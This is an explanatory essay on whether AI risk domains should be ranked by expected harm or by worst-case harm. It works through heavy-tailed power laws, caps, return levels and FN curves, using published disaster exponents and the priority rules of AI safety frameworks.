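# Expected Harm, Worst-Case Harm and Heavy Tails in the Ranking of AI Risk Domains

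## What are the two ways of ranking, and what is a heavy tail?

In AI safety, a risk domain is a class of harm that AI could cause or worsen. Examples include cyberattacks, chemical misuse, and biological misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to help make or release a pathogen. AI companies and government institutes test new systems for the capabilities that matter in each domain, such as the ability to guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure.

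In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models and would start where risks were "both significant and plausible". Now renamed the AI Security Institute, it lists six domains in *Our Research Agenda*, including cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science. It chose them because they could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. The institute adds that the list may change as it learns more about the "severity and prevalence" of emerging risks. Severity and prevalence are different quantities, so an institute that has data on both still needs some way to combine them.

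Companies face the same choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets five conditions for the domains that OpenAI tracks most closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy. None of the five conditions asks how often the harm would happen. And although biological and chemical threats share a category, OpenAI runs the biological evaluations first, because it judges the potential severity of biological threats to be higher. That is close to ranking by the worst case. (These are the rules of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the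 Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.)

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review of companies' frameworks, includes a criterion for the "prioritization of severe and probable risks". Google DeepMind's framework scored 10% on this criterion. The reviewers found a general preference for domains where severe harm "may be most likely", but no list of scenarios and no detailed case for choosing these domains over others.

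### Expected harm and three kinds of worst case

Expected harm is the harm that a domain does per year, averaged over all outcomes:

expected harm = event rate × mean severity

The event rate is the expected number of events per year above a stated minimum size. Mean severity is the average harm of these events. Harm here means deaths, unless the text gives a sum of money.

Worst-case harm is a looser term, used for at least three quantities. Sometimes it means the maximum, which is the most deaths a single event in the domain could cause. A maximum exists only if something limits the harm, and that limit is called the domain's cap. The world's population limits every domain's cap to roughly eight billion deaths at most, and many domains have a far lower cap.

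Engineers who build for the hundred-year flood use a different quantity, the return level, which is the size that events reach or exceed on average once in a stated number of years. Regulators often prefer the probability of exceeding a threshold, such as the chance that at least one event in a given year causes more than one million deaths.

Three imaginary domains show how much the ranking depends on whether we use expected harm or worst-case harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, every event within a domain kills the same number of people.

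| Domain | Events per year | Deaths per event (also the maximum) | Expected harm, deaths per year | 100-year return level, deaths | Yearly chance of an event above one million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 0 |
| C | 0.0004 | 2,000,000 | 800 | 0 | 0.04% |

Domain A leads on expected harm. Domain C leads on the maximum and on the chance of passing a million deaths. Domain B leads on the 100-year return level, where C scores zero because its event occurs only once in 2,500 years. At the 5,000-year return level, C's score rises to two million. The term "worst case" therefore doesn't determine a ranking without a specific measure and, for a return level, a number of years.

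Another weakness of the threshold version is that it ignores how far past the threshold an event goes. Suppose that two domains each have an event that kills more than one million people once in a hundred years. These events kill 1.1 million people in one domain and an average of 50 million in the other. The domains tie on the threshold measure, though these events add 11,000 expected deaths a year in the first and 500,000 in the second. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a mathematical book on extreme events, Taleb (2020) treats it as a common error to multiply the probability of passing a threshold by the harm at the threshold and take the product for the expected harm. When harm grows with the size of the event, that product can be close to the expected harm only if extreme events are very rare.

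OpenAI also defines severe harm by a threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that kills 5,000 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million both meet it.

The two rules could rank road crashes and epidemics differently. Crashes kill people every day, a few at a time. The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses car accidents as an example of a hazard with hardly any large events, since most involve one or two cars. Epidemics may kill few people for years, and then one kills millions. Epidemics rank first on any reasonable definition of the worst case. Their rank on expected harm depends on how much the rare, very large epidemics add to the average, which we can't determine from a few decades of records without one.

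Taleb is scathing about people who rank risks by recent death counts. Only two Americans died of Ebola in 2016, and commentators concluded that the public should worry more about diabetes. He asks which of the two would be the more likely cause if a newspaper reported that two billion people had suddenly died. He reasons that Ebola is contagious, so a neighbour's infection raises your own chance of infection, whereas a neighbour's drowning in a swimming pool doesn't make you more likely to drown. He grants that for a single person the risk from a contagious disease can be smaller than the risk from a car. He is right that a short record is a poor guide to the average toll of epidemics, but this doesn't establish that the true average is higher than that of road crashes, which would require knowing something about the tail.

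### Thin tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. Human height has a thin tail. Taleb imagines drawing two people at random whose heights add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unusual. By far the most likely combination is two people of about 2.05 metres each. If the two people instead have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000, far from $18 million each. Wealth has a heavy tail, so one enormous value is a more probable explanation for the total than two large ones.

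The normal curve, which describes height well, has thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. The chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, and the chance of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of one value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion. Two large deviations are therefore nearly two thousand times as likely as a single deviation of twice the size.

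People who assume a thin tail when the real one is heavy can greatly underestimate the largest cases. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of American cities. The 600 largest had an average of 165,719 inhabitants in the 2000 census. If their sizes followed a normal curve fitted to the same data, the largest city would be expected to have about 780,000 people, but New York had eight million.

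They also consider the opposite error, treating the heights of Americans as if they followed a power law, a particular kind of heavy tail, with about the same average as now. Some 60,000 people would then be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and another 180 million would stand 17 centimetres high. With a heavy tail, the average describes almost nobody, because a few huge values raise it far above the many small ones. Taleb adds that as a tail gets heavier, more outcomes fall close to the centre and fewer are moderately large, while the rare extreme ones grow, so a heavy-tailed domain would usually produce a long run of small events.

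In technical usage, a tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws have heavy tails, and so do some other distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. A lognormal with a wide enough spread can behave much like a power law.

### The power law and its exponent

For a power law, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

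P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α), for x above L

Here X is the death toll of an event, L is the minimum size and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. The formula applies only above L, which has to be estimated in real data. In the terrorism records that Clauset and colleagues studied, the power law begins at 12 deaths.

Multiplying x by k divides the chance of exceeding it by k^α, whatever the value of x. In Taleb's example, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million, and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, so the exponent α is 2, since 2² = 4.

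A smaller α means a heavier tail. The table compares three values of α. Its last column assumes one event per year above a minimum size of 1,000 deaths.

| α | Chance that an event is at least ten times a given size, if it reaches that size | The same for a thousand times | 100-year return level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 63 | 2.2 million deaths |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 deaths |
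| 1.4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 16,000 | 27,000 deaths |

At ten times the size, the three exponents give fairly similar chances of one in four, one in ten and one in twenty-five. The gap widens with every further factor of ten, and at a thousand times the size the heaviest tail gives a chance about 250 times that of the lightest. The return levels come from the same formula. If λ is the event rate and T the number of years, the return level is the x at which λ(x/L)^(−α) equals 1/T, which gives x = L(λT)^(1/α). All three domains in the table have the same event rate and minimum size, so α alone accounts for the range in the hundred-year event, from 27,000 deaths to more than two million.

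The exponent also depends on the unit of harm. For hurricanes, Hanson lists an exponent of 0.98 for dollar losses and 0.58 for deaths.

There is a trap in the literature here. Some papers report the exponent of the exceedance curve, which is the α in the formula above. Others report the exponent of the density, the curve that shows how thickly events cluster around each size. The density measures how steeply the exceedance curve falls, so differentiating the formula (and changing the sign) gives

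f(x) = (α/L)(x/L)^(−(α+1))

and the exponent has gone up by one. Both camps tend to call their number alpha. Clauset and colleagues use the density and report 2.38 for deaths from terrorism; Hanson, who uses the exceedance curve, gives 1.4. The two figures agree, once one is subtracted from 2.38 and the result rounded.

Mistaking a density exponent for an exceedance exponent matters because a power law without a cap has an infinite mean when its exceedance exponent, α, is 1 or below. Clauset and colleagues give a density exponent of 1.80 for wars. Someone who read that as α would conclude that the mean is finite, but the converted figure is 0.80, which implies an infinite mean if there is no cap. From here on, α always means the exponent of the exceedance curve, and figures from papers that use the density are converted by subtracting 1.

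### The argument under test

Hanson argued in 2007 that when a power law's exponent is below one, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events. If death tolls from AI follow a power law with a heavy enough tail, the domains with the largest possible events should rank first on both expected harm and worst-case harm, so the choice between the two rules seems to lose its importance. Those would be the pandemic-class domains, where harm can spread from person to person, so one event could reach much of the world's population.

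Hanson, writing about wars, earthquakes and plagues, warned that his exponents can only be known to apply within the range of sizes that the data cover. He added that researchers dispute whether a power law is the best description even within that range, but he set those disputes aside and used it as a reference case. A ranking of AI risks also relies on the assumption of a power law, and relies on it most in the part of the curve where nobody has any data.

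## Why does a heavy tail tie the average to the largest events?

Hanson's claim is about a single kind of disaster, and we can check it with little more than the exceedance curve. We assume that death tolls in one domain follow a power law with exponent α, from a minimum of L deaths to a cap of H.

### The mean of a capped power law

We can build up an average death toll one death at a time. An event that kills 5,000 people has a first death, a second death and so on up to a five-thousandth. The average toll is therefore the chance that an event has a first death, plus the chance that it has a second, and so on. Every event kills at least L people, so the first L terms are all 1 and add up to L. Beyond that point the terms follow the exceedance curve, and their sum is the area under it from L to H:

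mean = L + ∫ (x/L)^(−α) dx, with x running from L to H

The integral of x^(−α) is x^(1−α)/(1−α), which gives

mean = L + L^α (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / (1 − α), for α other than 1

When α is exactly 1 the curve is L/x, whose integral is a logarithm:

mean = L (1 + ln(H/L)), for α = 1

Stopping the area at H counts any outcome beyond H as H. If α is 0.6, L is 1,000 deaths and H is one billion, the power law puts about one event in 4,000 above a billion deaths. Counting each of those events as a billion deaths gives a mean of 626,000. Discarding them and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining events would lower the mean to 375,000.

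The next table shows the mean death toll per event for different caps, again with a minimum of 1,000 deaths.

| Cap, deaths | α = 0.6 | α = 1 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38,100 | 7,910 | 3,342 |
| 1 billion | 626,000 | 14,800 | 3,490 |
| 8 billion | 1,441,000 | 16,900 | 3,496 |
| None | infinite | infinite | 3,500 |

At an exponent of 1.4, the cap hardly matters. Setting it at a million deaths when the truth was eight billion would make the estimated average wrong by less than 5%. At 0.6, the same mistake would make the estimate almost forty times too small. If no past event has come near the cap, past events can't show where it lies, so at low exponents the average depends heavily on a number that has to come from outside the data.

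### What each band of severity adds

Events that kill between 100,000 and 1 million people do, on average, ten times the harm of events that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, but they are rarer by a factor of 10^α, where α is the tail exponent. The larger events therefore add 10/10^α, or 10^(1−α), times as much to the mean as the smaller ones. That factor is about 2.5 when α is 0.6, exactly 1 when α is 1, and about 0.4 when α is 1.4.

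This table splits up the mean for a cap of one billion deaths. The figures are deaths per event, rounded.

| Size of event, deaths | α = 0.6 | α = 1 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,110 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5,700 | 2,300 | 840 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 14,300 | 2,300 | 330 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 35,900 | 2,300 | 130 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 90,300 | 2,300 | 50 |
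| 100 million to 1 billion | 226,800 | 2,300 | 20 |
| At the cap | 251,200 | 1,000 | 4 |

The dividing line falls at 1 because at that exponent the gain in size and the loss in frequency cancel. Hanson gives the example of earthquake energy, which has an exponent of about 1. Earthquakes with energies between E/2 and E are twice as common as those between E and 2E, but each releases half as much energy, so the two groups release the same total energy.

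When α is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the one below it, and the mean approaches Lα/(α − 1) as the cap rises. When α equals 1, each band adds the same amount, so the mean grows without limit as the cap rises, though slowly. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one below it. The mean again grows without limit, and raising the cap tenfold multiplies it by roughly 10^(1−α).

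When α is below 1 and the cap lies far above the minimum, the formula for the mean simplifies to

mean ≈ H × P(X > H) / (1 − α)

The average is approximately the cap times the chance that an event reaches it, times a constant. In the example, a billion deaths times one chance in 3,981, divided by 0.4, is 628,000, close to the exact mean of 626,000. Within one domain, the average is therefore closely linked to the maximum, and the small events that make up most of the record contribute almost nothing to it.

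The further the exponent is below 1, the more of the expected harm comes from the largest events. With the same minimum and cap, events that kill at least 100 million people account for 76% of the mean at an exponent of 0.6, 52% at 0.8 and 37% at 0.9. An exponent just under 1 makes an uncapped mean infinite, but once there is a cap, it doesn't put most of the expected deaths in the very largest events, and people who quote the argument tend to need to show that it does.

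*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay on prioritising among possible futures, suggests measuring the share of expected harm that comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of outcomes, which avoids having to choose a threshold in deaths. One of its suggested tests for "extreme outcome dominance" is whether the worst 1% account for more than half of the expected harm. In the example above, the worst 1% of events supply 95% of the mean at an exponent of 0.6, 69% at 1 and 27% at 1.4. The two heavier tails meet this test, but the lightest does not, even though it is still a power law.

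The largest events can dominate the average even if the distribution isn't a power law. The essay counts a lognormal with a wide spread as a plausible example. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the worst 1% of outcomes supply 37% of the mean, and at 3 they supply 75%. A lognormal always has a finite mean, so harm can be highly concentrated without an infinite average, and rejecting the power law doesn't rule out that concentration. The essay is lukewarm about applying the idea widely. It finds that common sense only moderately supports a focus on the worst cases, and notes that people seem to pay no attention to an earthquake that would kill half the population.

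### One event that outweighs the rest

The calculations so far average over everything that could happen. A real record contains a limited number of events, and a heavy tail tends to appear in it as one event far larger than the others.

Taleb showed this for two values with his pairs of heights and fortunes. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, does the same with twenty draws that happen to add up to 200, from a distribution with a mean of 1. If the tail is thin, each draw is probably near 10, but if it is heavy, one draw is probably close to 200. Wierman calls the thin-tailed pattern a conspiracy, because many moderately large values must coincide, and the heavy-tailed pattern a catastrophe.

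Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. Its exact definition varies, as *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) points out, but every version includes the idea that a sum is most likely to be large because one of its terms is large. Taleb's formal version divides the chance that the sum of several independent draws exceeds some level by the chance that the largest draw alone exceeds it. This ratio approaches 1 as the level rises.

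The principle holds for subexponential distributions, a class much wider than the power laws. According to *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018), the class includes some Weibull distributions, whose tails fall faster than any power law and whose means are finite. The principle describes totals that are already extremely large, so it doesn't imply that the largest event dominates an ordinary long record. That dominance requires an exponent below 1.

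The largest of n events is typically about the size that one event in n exceeds, which is L × n^(1/α) by the return-level formula. When α is above 1, the total grows in proportion to n, which is faster than the largest event grows. For example, if α is 1.4 and the minimum L is 1,000 deaths, the largest of 100 events kills about 27,000 people, or 8% of the expected total of 350,000. The largest of 10,000 events kills about 720,000, or 2% of the expected total of 35 million. When α is below 1, the total grows at the same rate as the largest event, so the largest event's share doesn't shrink as n grows.

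Bingham and Teugels worked out the size of that share in 1981. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, restates their theorem that, for a power law with α between 0 and 1, the ratio of the total to the largest event averages 1/(1 − α) in a long record. This is the same constant that linked the mean to the cap. The total is about 1.7 times the largest event when α is 0.41, 2.5 times at 0.6, and ten times at 0.9. Nguyen, who was studying interference in wireless networks, also shows that the largest term's share rises steadily as α falls. The common claim that a heavy-tailed total is mostly its largest member is about right for α up to a half, but considerably exaggerated at 0.9.

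### The maximum-to-sum ratio

The same mathematics provides a check on whether a mean is finite. The check is to compute, after each event in a record, the ratio of the largest toll so far to the sum of all tolls so far. By a 1980 theorem of O'Brien, which Nguyen also reports, this ratio tends to zero if and only if the mean is finite. A plot of the ratio that sinks towards zero suggests a finite mean. If the ratio stays high, or jumps back up whenever an event sets a new maximum, the mean may be infinite.

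Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, drew this plot for deaths in major pandemics over about 2,500 years and used it as central evidence that pandemics have an extremely heavy tail. They also warned that the plot doesn't mean the risk is infinite, since a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive.

A quantity with an obvious upper limit can behave as if its mean were infinite when events rarely reach that limit. With an exponent of 0.6, a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a cap of one billion, only about one event in 4,000 reaches the cap. A record of a few hundred events will usually contain none, so a plot of the largest event's share of total deaths looks the same as it would without a cap. That share must eventually fall to zero, but only after far more pandemics than history has recorded.

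The check can mislead in the other direction too. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) simulated a lognormal with parameters that suit the epidemic data. A lognormal has a finite mean with or without a cap, so the ratio must go to zero, but it can do so very slowly. This seems a serious limitation, because a ratio that stays high in a short record could come from either a power law with α below 1 or a wide lognormal. A ratio that drops quickly is decent evidence for a finite mean. A high ratio still shows that the sample average is unreliable, since that is true in both cases.

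### Hanson's chapter

Hanson's chapter on social collapse, drafted in 2007, appeared in the 2008 Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argues that a modern economy depends on many specialised systems, so a large disruption can do damage out of proportion to its direct effects. To find out which disasters could be large enough to matter, he collected published estimates of their exponents. The last column of this table applies the factor 10^(1−α) to his figures.

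| Disaster | Unit of harm | α | What each tenfold band adds, relative to the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough and measles | deaths | 0.26 | 5.5 times |
| Wars | deaths | 0.41 | 3.9 times |
| Earthquakes | deaths | 0.41 | 3.9 times |
| Hurricanes | deaths | 0.58 | 2.6 times |
| Forest fires | area | 0.66 | 2.2 times |
| Floods | deaths | 1.35 | 0.45 times |
| Tornadoes | deaths | 1.4 | 0.40 times |
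| Terrorist attacks | deaths | 1.4 | 0.40 times |

Hanson concluded that we should worry only somewhat about floods, tornadoes and terrorism, and much more about the disasters with exponents below one. If the power law holds for very large events, most of the expected deaths from wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues come from events that kill a large fraction of humanity. Anyone willing to spend money to prevent small wars should therefore be willing to spend far more to prevent enormous ones.

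The estimates vary in reliability. The exponent for plagues comes from two familiar childhood diseases, which are weak evidence about the worst possible pandemic. The exponent for wars is about half the 0.80 that follows from Clauset and colleagues' estimate. Earthquakes are the most difficult case because their exponent is as low as that of wars, which by the same reasoning implies that most expected earthquake deaths come from earthquakes that kill a large share of the world's population. But an earthquake shakes one region, and it is hard to see how it could kill billions unless most of the deaths came from a collapse that followed. Hanson allows for such a collapse. A more natural reading is that the cap for earthquakes lies far below the world's population, and that the power law stops well before the sizes at which his conclusion applies.

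He says that we should worry less than his analysis of the reference case suggests about any disaster whose largest events are rarer than the power law implies, and more about any disaster whose largest events are more common.

Something has to happen to the curve as it nears the whole population, and here Hanson considered two possibilities. Let S be the severity that the power law assigns to an event, T the population and D the number who die. With a hard cutoff, D equals S until S reaches T, and beyond that everyone dies. (The draft's formula has "max" where the sense requires "min".) This is the same treatment of the cap as in the formula above. It would suit a disaster that people are about equally able to survive. With a soft cutoff,

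1/D = 1/S + 1/T

so an event of severity T kills half the population, and stronger events kill more without ever quite killing everyone. This suits a disaster that some people can survive much better than others, because they live in remote places or have stores of food.

Hanson wrote that if we care only about the number of deaths, then for disasters with low exponents our concern should peak at events that kill roughly half of humanity, falling slowly for smaller events and quickly for larger ones. The figure of roughly half comes from the soft cutoff. Each band of severity contributes expected deaths in proportion to S^(−α) × D, which is largest when D is (1 − α) times the population. For an exponent of 0.41, that is 59% of humanity.

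Using a curve that roughly follows the record of war deaths, Hanson finds that the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is about one in a thousand with the hard cutoff and less than one in three million with the soft one. Expected deaths change much less. At an exponent of 0.41, switching from the hard cutoff to the soft one lowers them by only about a fifth. So the average depends on events that kill a large part of the population, and much less on whether anybody survives. A ranking by the chance of extinction is also a worst-case ranking, since it uses the probability of exceeding a threshold, but the link between the average and the extremes gives it little support. Hanson treats extinction as a separate and greater harm because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

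A later forum post, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, illustrates the same gap. In its analysis, 98.8% of annual conflict deaths come from cases in which deaths are at least 0.01% of the world population, or about 800,000 people today. Yet across the best-fitting distributions, the median estimate of the yearly chance that a conflict causes extinction is zero.

Even if nearly all the expected harm lies in the largest events, it doesn't follow that all the effort should go into measures designed for them. Hanson notes that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, so the best way to prevent the largest may be to prevent or contain the small ones. For other hazards, protecting people in small events conflicts with protecting them in large ones. His example is the advice to stay put during a small fire in a large building, which proved deadly in the World Trade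 Center.

Within one domain, an exponent well below 1 makes mean severity depend mainly on the largest possible events, provided that the power law continues up to the cap. But expected harm is mean severity multiplied by the event rate, which the derivation does not cover. Doubling the number of events per year doubles a domain's expected harm without changing its maximum. A domain with a lower cap could therefore have the higher expected harm if its events were common enough.

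## When do the two rankings put the same domain first?

How common the smaller events would have to be depends on the caps and the tail exponent. In two imaginary domains, A and B (not those in the opening table), death tolls follow a power law with the same exponent α and the same minimum L. The domains differ only in their caps, with H_A higher than H_B, and their event rates, λ_A and λ_B.

Multiplying an event rate by a mean severity is safe if the number of events in a year is independent of their size. Insurers often assume this, as do Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) in *Dark Speculation*, which proposes that underwriters estimate losses from imagined AI catastrophes. In their starting model, events arrive at random around a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and each event's loss is drawn independently from a single distribution. They call the model simplistic, but it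 has some historical support. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that large wars of the last 500 years appear to have followed a Poisson process. A constant rate is harder to believe for AI misuse because the systems keep changing, so the rates below are best read as rates for one particular year.

### The frequency condition

If m_A and m_B are the mean severities, A leads on expected harm as long as λ_A × m_A is larger than λ_B × m_B. In other words, A leads as long as

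λ_B / λ_A < m_A / m_B

When α is below 1 and a cap lies far above L, the mean is close to L^α × H^(1−α) / (1 − α), as the previous section showed. L and α are the same in both domains, so most of this expression cancels, leaving

λ_B / λ_A < (H_A / H_B)^(1−α), approximately

The power 1 − α greatly reduces A's advantage. If A's cap is a thousand times B's, A keeps its lead in expected harm only while B's events are less than about 16 times as frequent as A's at an exponent of 0.6, four times at 0.8, and twice at 0.9. An exponent below 1 is therefore not enough by itself to guarantee that the two rankings put the same domain first.

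As an illustrative example, let L be 1,000 deaths, A's cap eight billion (roughly the world's population) and B's cap 20,000. Real caps for chemical harm, and the case for a lower cap on epidemics, come later. The table uses the exact formula for the mean.

| α | Mean deaths per event, A | Mean deaths per event, B | How many times as frequent B's events must be to overtake A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,441,000 | 6,800 | 212 |
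| 0.8 | 116,000 | 5,100 | 23 |
| 1 | 16,900 | 4,000 | 4.2 |
| 1.4 | 3,500 | 2,750 | 1.3 |

Suppose A has one event per century. At an exponent of 0.6, B needs more than two events a year, each killing at least 1,000 people, to overtake A. At 1.4, one such event every 78 years is enough.

The approximation would have given 174 in the first row instead of 212. It overstates B's mean because B's cap is only 20 times the minimum. We shouldn't use it at exponents of 1 and above. When α is 1, for example, it gives a ratio of exactly 1, whereas the true ratio is 4.2.

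The ratios depend somewhat on what happens to the probability beyond the cap. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains why insurance statisticians cut off a tail in the first place: an uncapped curve gives some probability to losses that are impossible, such as a loss larger than a policy's limit or a building's value. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare several ways of making the cut. The table counts any outcome beyond the cap as the cap, as before. Discarding those outcomes instead changes the ratios from 212, 4.2 and 1.3 to 208, 5.0 and 1.4, which would rarely alter a ranking. (They prefer a third method, a smooth transformation that avoids an abrupt edge at the cap.)

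The smallest event size counted can matter much more. The condition compares rates of events that kill at least 1,000 people, but records of common harms usually start at far smaller sizes. Suppose B's power law continues down to 10 deaths and A's does not. Adding the smaller events raises B's expected harm by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.6, but nearly eightfold if it is 1.4. At 1.4, where the tail is lighter, counting small events could be enough to put B ahead of A in expected harm.

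### Ranking by the maximum

The maximum doesn't depend on frequency, so A ranks first by that measure whatever the event rates. A therefore ranks first by both expected harm and the maximum exactly when the frequency condition holds.

OpenAI's requirement of a plausible route to severe harm comes close to this rule, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* takes "plausible" to suggest only that the probability must not be zero. On that reading, a domain whose one terrible event comes once in a million years would pass the test as easily as one where it comes once a decade. The paper adds that probability enters later, since OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels implicitly reflect both how likely and how severe the harm is, but it criticizes OpenAI for giving little detail on how it determines either.

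### Ranking by the return level

A return level does depend on the event rate. In the next table both domains have 0.1 events a year, or one per decade.

| α | 100-year return level, A | 100-year return level, B | Return period beyond which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 20,000 | 60 years |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 years |
| 1.4 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 660 years |

At exponents of 1 and 1.4, the hundred-year event is the same size in both domains, even though A's cap is 400,000 times B's. The caps make no difference until the return level reaches the lower one. At an exponent of 0.6, the return level reaches B's cap, so the hundred-year event is 20,000 in B and 46,000 in A.

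The last column comes from setting A's return level equal to B's cap, which gives a period of (H_B/L)^α / λ_A years. B's event rate doesn't appear in this formula because B's events never exceed 20,000 deaths, however common they become. A therefore leads on the return level at any period longer than this. At shorter periods, B can lead if its events are more common than A's.

The two rules can also agree on the domain with the lower cap. Suppose B has an exponent of 1.4 and one event a year instead of one per decade. B then leads on expected harm, by about 2,750 deaths a year to 350, and on the 100-year return level, by 20,000 deaths to 5,200. A ranks first only by the maximum or by the return level for a period of more than 660 years.

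The worst event of a century is often larger than the hundred-year event. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) puts the chance of passing a return level at least once within its own period at about 63%. When the tail is heavy, the worst event can be far above that level. At an exponent of 0.6 and a rate of 0.1 events a year, A's hundred-year event kills 46,000 people, but one century in twenty would contain an event that kills more than 6.5 million. A return level for a single period gives little information about this part of the tail.

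### Ranking by the chance of passing a threshold

Here the result depends on whether the threshold is above or below B's cap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Every event in A and B kills at least 1,000 people, so ranking them by the chance of passing 50 deaths is the same as ranking them by event rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted physical harm as catastrophic above one million deaths. B's cap is below that threshold, so B scores zero however many events it has.

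The following table compares all the measures. The exponent is 0.6, A has one event per century, and B has one per year.

| Measure | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, deaths per year | 14,400 | 6,800 | A |
| Maximum, deaths | 8 billion | 20,000 | A |
| 100-year return level, deaths | 1,000 | 20,000 | B |
| 1,000-year return level, deaths | 46,000 | 20,000 | A |
| Yearly chance of an event above 50 deaths | 1% | 63% | B |
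| Yearly chance of an event above 1 million deaths | 0.016% | 0 | A |

This case is favourable to the argument being tested because the tail is very heavy and the caps differ hugely. Expected harm and maximum harm both rank A first. But a regulator who planned for the hundred-year event, or used a low legal threshold, would rank B first.

The cyberattack estimates in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) show the difference between annual harm and the harm from a single incident. The paper proposes common thresholds for AI companies and bases those for misuse on expected harm, which is the event rate (attempts per year times the chance of success) times the harm per success.

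Their headline estimate is that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. About 73% of that comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware, in incidents that each cause far less than a billion dollars in harm. These incidents make up most of the total when we rank by expected harm, but they add nothing when we rank by the chance that a single incident causes more than a billion dollars in harm.

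The 73% is weak evidence about real cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate of $500 billion (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) for annual cyber harm without AI, and chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to that estimate. They acknowledge that the dominance of small attacks is a modelling choice. But the example shows how a large annual total can consist mainly of events that fall below any threshold of this kind.

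### When agreement is certain

Engineers can draw all of this on one graph, called an FN curve, which is the exceedance curve multiplied by the event rate. The area under it is therefore the expected number of deaths per year, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, points out.

One domain ranks ahead of another, whichever rule is used, if its FN curve is higher at every size the other can reach and its cap is higher too. It leads on expected harm because the area under its curve is larger. It is also more likely to pass any threshold within its reach, and its return level is higher at any period long enough to expect an event. Its maximum is higher because its cap is.

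Statisticians call this kind of ordering stochastic dominance. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define one random loss as smaller than another in this order if, for every x, its chance of exceeding x is no larger than the other's. Most common risk measures, including the quantiles behind return levels, preserve this order. It also applies when the means are infinite. If A and B had no caps and an exponent of 0.6, both would have infinite expected harm, so expected harm couldn't rank them, but the domain with the higher event rate would still have the higher curve everywhere.

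A dominates B, meaning that A's FN curve is at least as high everywhere, only if A's events are at least as common as B's, because the two curves start at their event rates and fall at the same speed until B reaches its cap. At an exponent of 0.6, if B's events are between 1 and 212 times as frequent as A's, A leads on expected harm and on the maximum, but the curves cross, and B ranks first at low thresholds or short return periods. At an exponent of 1.4, this range runs only from 1 to 1.3. Beyond it, B leads on expected harm while A still has the higher maximum.

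Chen and Wang also cite a theorem that if two losses have the same finite mean and one dominates the other, their distributions must be identical. So if two domains have different loss distributions but the same finite expected harm, their curves must cross, and each is ahead at one or more thresholds.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, compare two engineering systems. One has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Each system has one expected death per year. The first ranks higher for thresholds below 10 deaths, and the second ranks higher for thresholds from 10 up to 100.

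The pair illustrates a further problem with judging risks by a single extreme point. Some safety regulators plot how often a system's accidents kill n or more people, and accept the system if its curve never rises above a limit line. If the limit is 1/n such accidents a year, each system's curve just touches the line. If we judge the systems together and double the limit to match, their joint curve never rises above 55% of the doubled limit. The systems were barely acceptable when judged separately and now look comfortably safe, although neither has changed. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, concluded that regulators should minimise average harm instead.

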